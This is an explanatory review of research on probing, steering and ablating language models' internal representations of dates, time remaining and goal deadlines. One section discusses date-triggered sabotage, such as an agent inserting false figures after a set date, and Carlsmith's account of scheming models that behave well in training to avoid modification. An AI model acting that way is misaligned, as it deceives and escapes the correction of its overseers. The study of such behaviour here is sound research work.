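# Probing and steering a language model's sense of the date and of time remaining while it pursues a goal

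## What are the date, the time remaining and the deadline of a goal inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which carry information about time. Researchers have used these to estimate the year a historical figure died and how much of a reply a model has left to write. Many models now work as agents, pursuing a goal through a long series of actions such as searching files or sending messages. Some goals are no longer worth pursuing after a certain time and others have no end date, and an agent's actions alone may not show which kind it has.

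In a proposed experiment, researchers would find the numbers inside the model that represent the date or the time left for a task. They would change those numbers partway through the task, without changing the text the model reads, and check whether the model still pursued its goal in the same way. Separate studies cover parts of this experiment, but no published study appears to have run all of it.

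### Tokens, activations and agents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with between 4,096 and 8,192 entries in Meta's Llama 2 models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two main parts, as described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the inner workings of models. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one such stream at every token position, running in parallel through the whole network.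 After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 32,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, so anyone who claims that a model represents the date has to specify the token and the layer.

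To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. A program gives the model instructions and the history so far, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. In the negotiation experiments in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), the agent is a model with fixed instructions, a record of the dialogue and a set format for making and accepting offers. The loop contains no clock, so unless the text states the time or the agent has a tool that reports it, the model can only estimate the date from its training data and the time elapsed from the conversation.

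Pursuing a goal over many steps means continuing to choose actions that lead towards it as circumstances change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case, in which an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B reads a maze as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze did not significantly change how well the agent did, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular mazes. Its mistakes were harder to interpret, because an agent that steps the wrong way may lack the goal, or may have the goal but be wrong about where things are. When the researchers reconstructed the agent's map of the maze from its activations, they found that, on average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze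 were right on that map. Deadlines raise the same difficulty. If an agent drops a task on Thursday that was due on Friday, the result may no longer matter to it, or it may have lost track of the days.

### Probing, steering and ablation

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of historical figures such as Cleopatra and Dante Alighieri through Llama 2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict each person's year of death from those activations, then tested it on names they had left out of the training. "Linear" means the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the probe predicts a later year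 the further an activation lies along it.

A linear probe is too simple to work out much of the answer on its own, so researchers often prefer it. But it can miss information that a model stores in a less direct form. In the maze study, a linear probe correctly identified 39% of the squares on an 11-by-11 grid, while a small neural network used as a probe identified about 76%.

A successful probe means that an activation contains enough information to predict the year. As Zhang and colleagues warn, this does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers have to interfere with the computation.

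Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. A common way to make the vector is to average the activations for prompts that evoke a property, average them again for prompts that evoke its opposite, and subtract the second average from the first. Researchers can also build a vector from features that a second network has learned to identify in the activations. The survey reproduces an example of this kind, in which a vector for happiness changes the tone of the model's replies even though the prompt is gloomy.

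Ablation means removing part of a model's computation to see what depends on it. The survey describes a team that found neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) that respond selectively to Chinese text. When the team set those neurons to zero, the model lost much of its ability to write Chinese and answered in English.

In a related method, activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of the model with one from a run on a different text, then check whether the answer changes to match that text. If replacing or removing a small set of directions within the activation is enough to change the answer, those directions form a causal subspace.

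The tokens that are best for reading a quantity may be poor places to change it. Arghal and colleagues decoded their maps from the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. In preliminary tests, patching those tokens at a single layer did not affect the agent's moves. Patches worked only when they covered all layers at once and were applied to the maze tokens or the token just before the move. An accurate probe for the date would therefore not show an experimenter where to intervene.

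### Five quantities and a report due on Friday

"Time" in a language model can mean at least five things. Suppose an agent is writing a report on the financial crisis of 2008. It is 2 pm on Wednesday, 14 October 2026, and the report is due on Friday at 5 pm.

| Quantity | Meaning | For this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | The date a model associates with a person, work or event named in the text | September 2008, for the collapse of Lehman Brothers |
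| Current date | The date a model takes to be now | 14 October 2026, if the model has it right |
| Remaining length | The number of tokens still to come in the model's own reply | 300 tokens, partway through a section of the report |
| Remaining time | The time or number of steps left before the task ends | 51 hours, or 40 actions if the operator has set such a limit |
| Outcome horizon | The latest moment at which results still count for a choice | Friday at 5 pm if a late report is worthless; years from now if its later use counts too |

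A probe trained on the dates of events does not necessarily track the current date, since Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 whether the agent is working in 2026 or in 2030. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) separately tests two senses of the current date. The declarative current year is the year a model gives when a prompt asks for it, while the associative current year is the year implied by the model's grammar. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as past, and its associative current year is the first year for which present or future verbs become more likely than past ones. An edit may change one of these current years without changing the other.

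*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) defines remaining length as the number of tokens left in a single reply before the special token that ends it. In the paper's example, a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?", the count runs 4, 3, 2, 1. The agent with the report may be five tokens from the end of a message with two days of work ahead, or it may be starting a long message one minute before the deadline.

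Remaining time is a property of the whole task, and the unit it is measured in matters. Sehgal and colleagues gave pairs of agents between 240 and 360 seconds to agree on a job contract, and in one condition each incoming message began with a notice such as "137 seconds left". Other pairs instead had a limit of five to nine turns. Agents that almost always reached a deal under a turn limit seldom did so when they knew only the total number of seconds, so a model that handles a budget of steps well may still handle a clock badly. Each message used up the clock at a rate of 150 words per minute, so longer messages left less time. A probe meant to measure remaining time from activations in such a task could therefore partly measure length instead.

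The time remaining also depends on the current date and the deadline. If the agent comes to treat Wednesday as Thursday, it should count 24 fewer hours. The same is true if its client brings the deadline forward by a day, although the date has not changed. An experimenter who shifts only the model's sense of the current date cannot assume that its estimate of the time remaining will also shift, because the model may not recompute it.

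*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "time horizon" for the outcome horizon, meaning the future moment at which outcomes are assessed against an objective. A horizon rules out some actions altogether. One of the paper's tests offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, such as $100,000, in ten years. If only results within the next one to five years matter, the larger sum arrives too late to be worth choosing, however large it is. This differs from impatience, because an impatient agent gives later results less weight but need not disregard all results after a certain moment.

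### Goals with and without a deadline

Under a deadline-bound goal, results have no value after a certain time. An agent whose goal is to have a report ready by 5 pm on Friday has no reason to continue at 5.01. Under a timeless goal, a result has value whenever it comes about, so an agent whose goal is that a good report should exist would carry on into the weekend if it could. Both agents might hurry on Friday afternoon if their access ends at 5 pm, because the agent with the timeless goal also loses its chance to act then. But if they can't finish the work, only the agent with the timeless goal has a reason to leave notes for whoever comes next.

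Date-gated behaviour switches on or off at a calendar date, regardless of how much time remains in the task. An agent might write accurate reports throughout 2026 and insert false figures into every report from 1 January 2027. Extending a Friday deadline by a week would give an agent with a deadline-bound goal another week of work, but it would not affect this switch. Sabotage is part of the risk, since van Adrichem and colleagues note that an adversary could trigger hidden behaviour by manipulating a model's estimate of the current year.

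Training may not settle whether a model's goal is deadline-bound or timeless, and the difference matters. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training responds directly to the consequences of a model's actions. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute episode. A model with the goal "get gold coins in this episode" would earn the reward, and so would one with the goal "get gold coins over all time", as long as it had few chances to give up coins now for more later. Once a model understands that it is in training, however, only the second goal gives it a motive to perform well in order to avoid modification and collect coins freely afterwards.

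A model might learn goals that outlast the episode partly because a time limit is an extra condition to learn. *Non-myopia stories* compares maximizing stamps indefinitely with maximizing them "up until 11:59 pm today", and considers the first goal simpler because it needs no duration. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem. The model could easily learn the goal of solving the problem, and that goal doesn't limit the value of a solution to those five minutes.

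Carlsmith's main counterargument is that training penalizes such a goal whenever it lowers reward. If the model spent its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would score badly, and training would push it away from that behaviour. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands its situation, since a scheming model might turn the offer down to keep its goal. How much training penalizes the goal therefore depends on how often the two goals conflict during training, which is an empirical question.

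A model may also have no definite goal, with or without a deadline. Carlsmith allows that training could produce a mix of habits and impulses that becomes a coherent aim only later, if ever. The maze agent's behavior is some reason to take this possibility seriously. In mazes where a key had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The researchers suggest it may have done so because keys so often mean progress in games.

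A goal's limit may be set in units other than hours or dates. Carlsmith separates calendar time from "model time", which might be measured in simulation steps, tokens, or actions, such as a budget of 100 clicks and keystrokes for an office task. A model trained under such a budget could learn to finish within 100 actions without learning anything about calendar deadlines. Changing that model's representation of the date would not change its limit, so an experimenter who tried nothing else could wrongly conclude that its goal has no deadline.

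## Can a linear probe recover dates from a model's activations?

A linear probe can recover the approximate dates of people, works and events named in a text. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's Llama 2 models, beginning with a study by Gurnee and Tegmark. Their probes place most names in roughly the right period, but researchers disagree about whether this accuracy requires anything like an internal timeline.

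### Training the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three datasets of names, titles and headlines with known dates. The largest contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Another contains 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so each comes with its creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". The third contains 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, taken from news desks that cover current events. Some artists released many songs, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing the artist. To prevent this, Gurnee and Tegmark put all of each creator's works in either the training set or the test set.

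They trained a separate probe for each layer, in models with between 7 billion parameters (7B) and 70 billion (70B). For one layer, the activations at the last token of each name form a table A, with one row per name and one column for each number in the activation. Y is the list of true dates, in the same order as the rows. W is the list of weights that the probe has to learn, one per column, and multiplying A by W gives the predicted dates. The method, ridge regression, picks the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

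‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The part before the plus sign adds up the squared errors of the predictions. The part after it adds up the squared weights and multiplies the total by λ (lambda), which sets how heavily the method penalizes large weights. The best weights, written Ŵ, have an exact formula:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means the inverse of the matrix in brackets. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by predicting each training name's date with a probe fitted to all the other names.

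The penalty matters because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens by splitting the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary. The weight on each direction is then

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the date and the position along the direction, v is the variance along the direction, and n is the number of names. Along some directions the activations barely vary from name to name, so v is close to zero. If λ is also zero, a tiny accidental covariance produces an enormous weight. Adding λ/n prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

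Emneby and colleagues saw overfitting when they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. They rescaled the years to have a variance of 1. Without a regularization penalty, the probe's mean squared error was 0.05 on the people it was trained on and 0.38 on new people. With a penalty, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28.

### Accuracy on names and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes by R², the share of the variation in the dates that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average date. They also trained nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives R² on test names, with activations taken 60% of the way through each model.

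| Dataset | 7B, linear | 7B, nonlinear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes never did noticeably better than the linear ones in these two models, so a linear probe seems to miss little of the information about dates. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

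R² measures error relative to the spread of the dates, so similar scores can correspond to very different errors in years. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment on historical figures with the 7B model and found nearly the same R², 0.78, with a median error of 95 years. For headlines, the 70B model's score of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half, assuming the headlines fall evenly across the decade. Both errors are far too large to distinguish dates a few days apart.

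The way the input is written also affects the probe's accuracy. In the 70B model, asking for the date before giving the name ("What was the release date of...") made little or no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves the date whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the name in capitals reduced it less. Adding a full stop to a headline and probing that token improved accuracy, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its end. An agent's history contains thousands of tokens, most irrelevant to any particular date, so a probe trained on bare names may be less accurate on it.

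### A timeline or a set of periods

A linear probe could predict dates well even if the model didn't represent their order. Suppose the activations only mark which century a person belongs to, with an unrelated direction for each century. The probe could learn to predict 1350 from the fourteenth-century direction and 1450 from the fifteenth-century one. The order of the centuries would then come from the dates used to train the probe, not from the model.

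To test whether probes rely on a separate label for each period, such as a century, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole block of time missing, then used them to predict dates inside the block. They measured each item's proximity error, which is the share of items whose predicted dates are closer to its true date than its own predicted date is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised it from 0.105 to 0.122, and leaving out a year of headlines raised it from 0.182 to 0.200. A probe that relied on a separate label for each century should have done much worse on a century it had never seen. But Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence, since the model could have many overlapping labels that don't follow the boundaries of centuries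 or decades.

Barenholtz removed much longer periods by dividing the historical figures into five blocks with about the same number of people and leaving out each in turn. R² for the 7B model fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The errors were largest at the two ends, where the probe had to predict dates outside its training range. The median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For the three blocks in between, it was 97 to 133 years, close to the overall error when no block was left out. A probe trained on events up to 2020 would also have to extrapolate to read dates in 2027.

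Barenholtz's main objection is that much simpler representations also contain dates. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a person's name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, without a language model processing the name. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. This comparison favours the article vectors, because each belongs to a known person, while the language model has to work out who a name refers to. Still, it shows that associations between people and the vocabulary of their era are enough for high accuracy. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding cannot establish that language models have a timeline, not that they lack one.

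He also found that the 7B model's advantage over word vectors lay mostly in picking the right century. Within a century, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years of death. That weak correlation may be due more to the probe than to the model. Differences within centuries make up only 0.4% of the variation in a dataset that covers nearly 3,000 years, so learning them would barely reduce a probe's error. When Emneby and colleagues restricted their data to twentieth-century births, their penalized probe accounted for about 72% of the variation among new people, in the same model. The activations therefore contain finer information, and a probe should be trained on the range of dates that matters for the experiment. It is unknown how much of this finer information word vectors also contain, because Barenholtz did not test them on the recent works or the headlines.

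### The geometry of months and years

Word associations can produce a timeline because years that are close together tend to appear in the same texts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting geometry from a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding methods in effect find the strongest patterns in this table and use them as coordinates for the words. If the entry for two dates depends only on the gap between them, these patterns are waves along the timeline.

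The gap between months wraps around, since December is next to January. The slowest waves are a sine and a cosine, which together place the twelve months on a circle. Years do not wrap around, so their slowest wave rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest. This gives a rough timeline, to which faster waves add ripples. A linear probe can combine the waves to predict the year, and each faster wave it includes makes the prediction more precise. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

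Fast waves have small amplitudes, which makes probing harder. The ridge penalty suppresses directions with little variance to keep out noise, but some of those directions may also contain the fine detail about dates. With a strong penalty, a probe could therefore recover the decade but not the year.

Researchers found similar patterns in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The features for days of the week formed a ring. The researchers also found a direction that roughly sorted features by historical period, even features that weren't about dates as such. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and Donald Trump's came later. The order was imperfect, with "medieval" near "fascism".

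A straight line only approximates how models arrange years. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) trained a probe on Llama-2-7B's activations for 29,503 works from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The probe learned which functions of the release date it could predict best, instead of having the year as a fixed target. The dates lay along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The activations encoded some functions of the date more precisely than the year itself, and a combination of these functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

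Models also judge the distances between years unevenly. For Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, 12 models rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most models, the formula that best predicted the ratings was one that measures each year from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is about eight times the distance between 1905 and 1915. The larger models showed this compression most clearly. However, Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance. When they instead looked for the years that each model distinguished most finely, the results were fairly clear for five models and ranged from 2010 to 2024. Separate models that turn text into vectors also placed distant years close together, so part of the pattern probably comes from the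 training text, which covers recent years more. Because the spacing is uneven, pushes of the same size may not always shift a model's date by the same number of years.

### Editing dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. The output of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", set this neuron's output to a series of fixed values, and recorded the probabilities for the next digit. For the song, film and book they tried, changing this neuron alone changed the decade the model predicted.

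They also set time neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, to see which predictions worsened most. For one neuron in layer 18, most of these were predictions of titles, such as the name of an album after the words "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". The neuron may therefore help the model predict titles that fit a period, as well as dates.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited birth years more systematically. They used partial least squares to find the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the birth year the model states, which can differ from the true one. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted the stated year with an R² of 0.91. They then added a direction to the activations for 100 new people, at 80 strengths, and asked the model for each person's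 birth year. The stated year tended to be later at higher strengths, with an average rank correlation of 0.84.

The edits also affected other answers. Pushing the 13B model along a birth-year direction changed the stated start of a person's career as consistently as the year of birth, and it also changed the year of death. These effects may be legitimate, since someone born later would usually start work and die later too. But in the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property an edit targeted and 0.53 for other properties, including unrelated ones such as the elevation of a place. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may partly use a general scale from small to large numbers. If so, pushing an agent's date forward could also change its sense of a budget or a word count, and any change in its behaviour would be hard to attribute to time.

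How well an edit works also depends on how the direction was found. Modell steered Llama-2-7B towards a chosen release year by following the curve, but Emneby and colleagues found that editing along their unpenalized birth-year direction had almost no effect.

### Training order as a source of error

Activations also contain information about when a model learned something, so a date probe could detect that instead of when an event happened. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in Memory* that Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, stores this information. They trained it further on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, split into six groups that the model saw one after another. They replaced every name with an invented one so that the model could not use what it already knew.

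Afterwards, the average activations for the six groups fell along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probe. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it toward that end, so the signal reflects the amount of training as well as its order. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

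A trace of training order in the activations would contaminate a date probe if the model had learned about newer events later in training or had been trained on them more often. When a developer updates a model with recent news, the model learns about newer events later. A probe trained on headlines might then get some of its accuracy from how recently the model learned about the events, and steering along its direction might make a fact seem recently learned without changing the date the model assigns to it. The size of this problem in practice is unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied additional training on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and did not test whether the order of a model's original training leaves the same trace.

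An experimenter could check for contamination by breaking the link between dates and training order. The data that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used already include dates of birth and death, so their design would need little change. The model would learn about invented people in several stages, each with the same mix of early and late dates. A sound date probe's predictions should follow the people's dates and have the same average for every stage. Training the model again on one stage's data should also not change the predicted dates for that stage.

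In their controls, the probe for training order fell to 50% when they mixed all the groups from the start, used a model without the extra training, or shuffled the probe's labels. Shuffling a date probe's labels would only show whether the probe can score well by chance. It would not reveal contamination, because it breaks the labels' link to training order as well as to the date.

### Event dates and today's date

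Even a date probe that passed all these checks would measure the dates of events, and a model can encode the year Dante died without representing today's date. In the basic version of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the input was only a name or a headline, with nothing to indicate the date of the conversation. The reference years that Li and colleagues estimated are closer to the present, but they are the years a model distinguishes most finely, which may not include the year it treats as current. To train a probe for the current date, researchers would need examples in which the date of the conversation changes while the people and events in it stay the same.

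## Does a model compute with the direction a date probe finds?

A model does not necessarily compute with the direction a date probe finds, and in the most direct test so far it apparently did not. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) tested small language models on how many days lie between two dates. Removing the directions that a date probe reads barely changed the answers, but removing other directions from the same layer made almost every answer wrong. An accurate date probe can therefore miss what the model relies on. It is less clear what those other directions contain, because removing them may have broken more than the model's handling of dates.

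### Why an accurate probe is not enough

Some probes succeed because the text makes the answer easy to recover. Fadnavis and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 1.4B, a small model with published copies from many stages of its training, to predict the day of the year that a prompt mentions. Each probe predicts the sine and cosine of the date's position on a circle of 365 days. The probe had an R² of 0.956 on the untrained model, whose weights were random, and 0.998 at the end of the model's training.

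The untrained network contained no knowledge of the calendar, but even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn to recognize the month from those. Always guessing the middle of the right month would give an R² of about 0.98, so recognizing the month is enough to score 0.956.

A probe can also read the date from a different direction than the model does. Suppose one number in the activation is the date plus some noise, and a second is the same noise alone. The most accurate probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing the date changes only the first number, moving the activation in the direction (1, 0), and later layers might read only that number. If someone removed the probe's direction, those layers would still receive the date, in a weaker and noisier form.

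The general case looks like this. Let x be the activation and z the date, each with its average subtracted. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and c the covariance between x and z. The best linear probe points along

Σ⁻¹c

Now let g be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's answer changes as each number in the activation changes. If activations vary equally in all directions, the direction whose removal affects the answer most is the top eigenvector of

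G = E[ggᵀ]

where E is the average over prompts. This is the direction to which the answer is most sensitive. Σ⁻¹c depends on how dates and activations vary together, while G depends on what the later layers do with the activations. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that nothing forces the two directions to line up.

### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that should represent one variable. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used this method to study questions about months in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One of their examples works as follows:

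1. Run the model on "two months after April" and save the activation at the last token. The correct answer is June.
2. Run it on "six months after October", where the correct answer is April, and save the activation at the same layer and the last token.
3. Run the April prompt again, but replace the part of the activation that should represent the starting month with the same part from the October prompt.
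4. Let the model finish. If it uses that part as the starting month, it should add two months to October and answer December.

December is not the answer to either prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying an answer from one run to the other.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits to Geiger and colleagues, finds the part to swap. That part is a subspace made up of k directions, which form the columns of a matrix R. If h₀ is the activation from the original prompt and h₁ is the one from the other prompt, the swap produces

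h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

Rᵀh gives an activation's coordinates along the k directions. The formula replaces those coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers adjust R, but not the model, to make the predicted answer (December, in the example) as likely as possible over many pairs of prompts. They then count how often the model gives the predicted answer on new pairs. A single direction can be enough. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies the method to grammar with k = 1.

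DAS searches for directions that change a model's output as intended, so its successes need controls. When van Adrichem and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for years, they also tried a random direction, repeated the search on a model with random weights, and swapped in values from words that were neither years nor numbers. The random direction did not reliably control the model's output, and the values from unrelated words mostly didn't either.

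Feucht and colleagues used eight directions to swap the starting month. When they did this just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. When they did it just after, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the feed-forward network had already combined the month with the number to add.

They then looked for the circle of months that probes find in language models. They found it at the month's own token, but at the last token, where the model works out the answer, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. The answer had already begun to emerge by layer 18. The model instead seems to work out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When the researchers swapped in activations from the prompt "6+8=", the model usually answered February.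 So although a probe can find the circle, the model does not appear to use it to do the sum.

### Counting the days between two dates

Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, while Fadnavis and colleagues studied durations, with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B, which answered 42% of the questions correctly. They trained a date probe on prompts that covered every day of the year in ten wordings. At layer 1, the probe had an R² of 0.98 on new prompts, only slightly above what the month alone would give.

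The study used a variant of DAS that removes the chosen directions instead of swapping coordinates between prompts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the search minimized or maximized the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) with those directions removed. Its main text and pseudocode describe minimizing the loss, but its list of symbols describes maximizing it. The search must have maximized the loss, because minimizing it would have found directions whose removal did as little harm as possible. The paper also reports negative final values for this loss, which cannot be negative, and that would make sense if the training code had flipped its sign. The DAS subspace in this study is therefore the set of directions whose removal did the most damage that the search could find.

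The table shows what happened when the researchers removed four directions at a time from layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Average angle to the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 87.6° (expected) |
| Date probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
| Directions to which the answer is most sensitive | 5 to 6 | 85.3° |
| Differences between the average activations for each date | 18.5 | 87.3° |
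| Directions of greatest variance | 18.5 | 86.7° |
| DAS subspace | 42 | 0° |

Removing the DAS subspace reduced accuracy from 42% to zero. When each subspace had only two directions, removing the DAS subspace reduced accuracy to 4%, while removing the probe's reduced it to 41%. Removing the directions identified by LEACE, a method for erasing everything that a linear probe can read about a property, did not lower accuracy either.

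The probe's directions were no closer to the DAS subspace than random ones would be. Fadnavis and colleagues measured the angle between the two subspaces by finding the pair of directions, one from each, that lie closest together. They measured the angle between that pair, repeated this with the remaining directions, and averaged the angles. For random subspaces with k directions in a space of d dimensions, the squared cosine of these angles averages k/d. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so four random directions should lie at about 87.6° to another four.

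Removing a DAS subspace had a similar effect in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.2 points. But the results for these models don't include a comparison with the probe's directions, so they replicate only the DAS half of the contrast. The full contrast did hold in Gemma 2 2B on a second task, 25 single-digit additions. A probe predicted the sum perfectly, but removing its directions did not lower accuracy, while removing a DAS subspace lowered it from 100% to 32%.

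### From calendar position to duration

To explain the gap, Fadnavis and colleagues propose that one part of the network identifies where a date falls in the calendar and another converts that position into a duration. They began with attention heads, the units within a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. For each head, they calculated how strongly it would link every pair of days in the year, then averaged the results for pairs the same number of days apart. In Gemma 2 2B, 24 heads stood out, mostly with peaks at gaps of about 30 or 61 days, roughly one and two months. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had peaks at the same gaps, and neither model had one at seven days. Removing any one of these heads made no difference, but removing the top ten lowered accuracy by 17.2 points.

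The researchers next measured what the later feed-forward networks add to the residual stream. The share of this output along the probe's directions peaked at layer 19. The share along the DAS subspace was below chance at layers 18 and 19, peaked at layer 20 and stayed above chance through layer 25, the last layer. The researchers conclude that layers 18 and 19 read the calendar position ("when") and layers 20 to 25 convert it into a duration ("how long").

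Features from sparse autoencoders fit this description. One feature close to the probe's directions responds to phrases such as "month of October", and another, close to the DAS subspace at layer 24, responds to phrases such as "past 24 hours". On this account, the probe doesn't capture the computation because it decodes a single day of the year, while the answer depends on the difference between two days.

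The account is plausible, but the evidence for its details is weak. Even at layer 20, the DAS subspace received only about half a percent of what the feed-forward network added, compared with 0.17% expected by chance. The researchers also ranked the heads by their estimated effect on the answer, and this ranking barely correlated (0.035) with the one based on monthly gaps. Some features in the later layers responded differently to long and short months, as a calculation of days would require, but removing them one at a time hardly affected the answers.

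### What the removal may have broken

An angle of 88° is weak evidence that the probe and the model use different directions, because almost any two small subspaces are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The directions of greatest variance were 86.7° from the DAS subspace, yet removing them still caused a drop of 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle limits the effect of a removal, but only by assuming that the answer depends on nothing outside the DAS subspace and that activations vary equally in all directions. The second assumption doesn't hold in Gemma 2 2B, where most of the variation was in about 12 directions.

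There may also be several subspaces whose removal ruins the answers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one search looked for four directions and another for twelve. The two subspaces they found had no direction closely in common, yet removing the first lowered the score by 44 points and removing the second lowered it by 35. A probe could be at right angles to one such subspace and overlap with another. The claim that the model does not need the probe's directions is therefore better supported by the 0.6-point loss than by the angle.

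The DAS removal also changed the activation much more than the removals it was compared with. The component it removed was about 19% as long as the whole activation, versus 4% for random directions and 3% for the probe's. A fairer control would remove directions that account for as much of the activation as the DAS subspace does.

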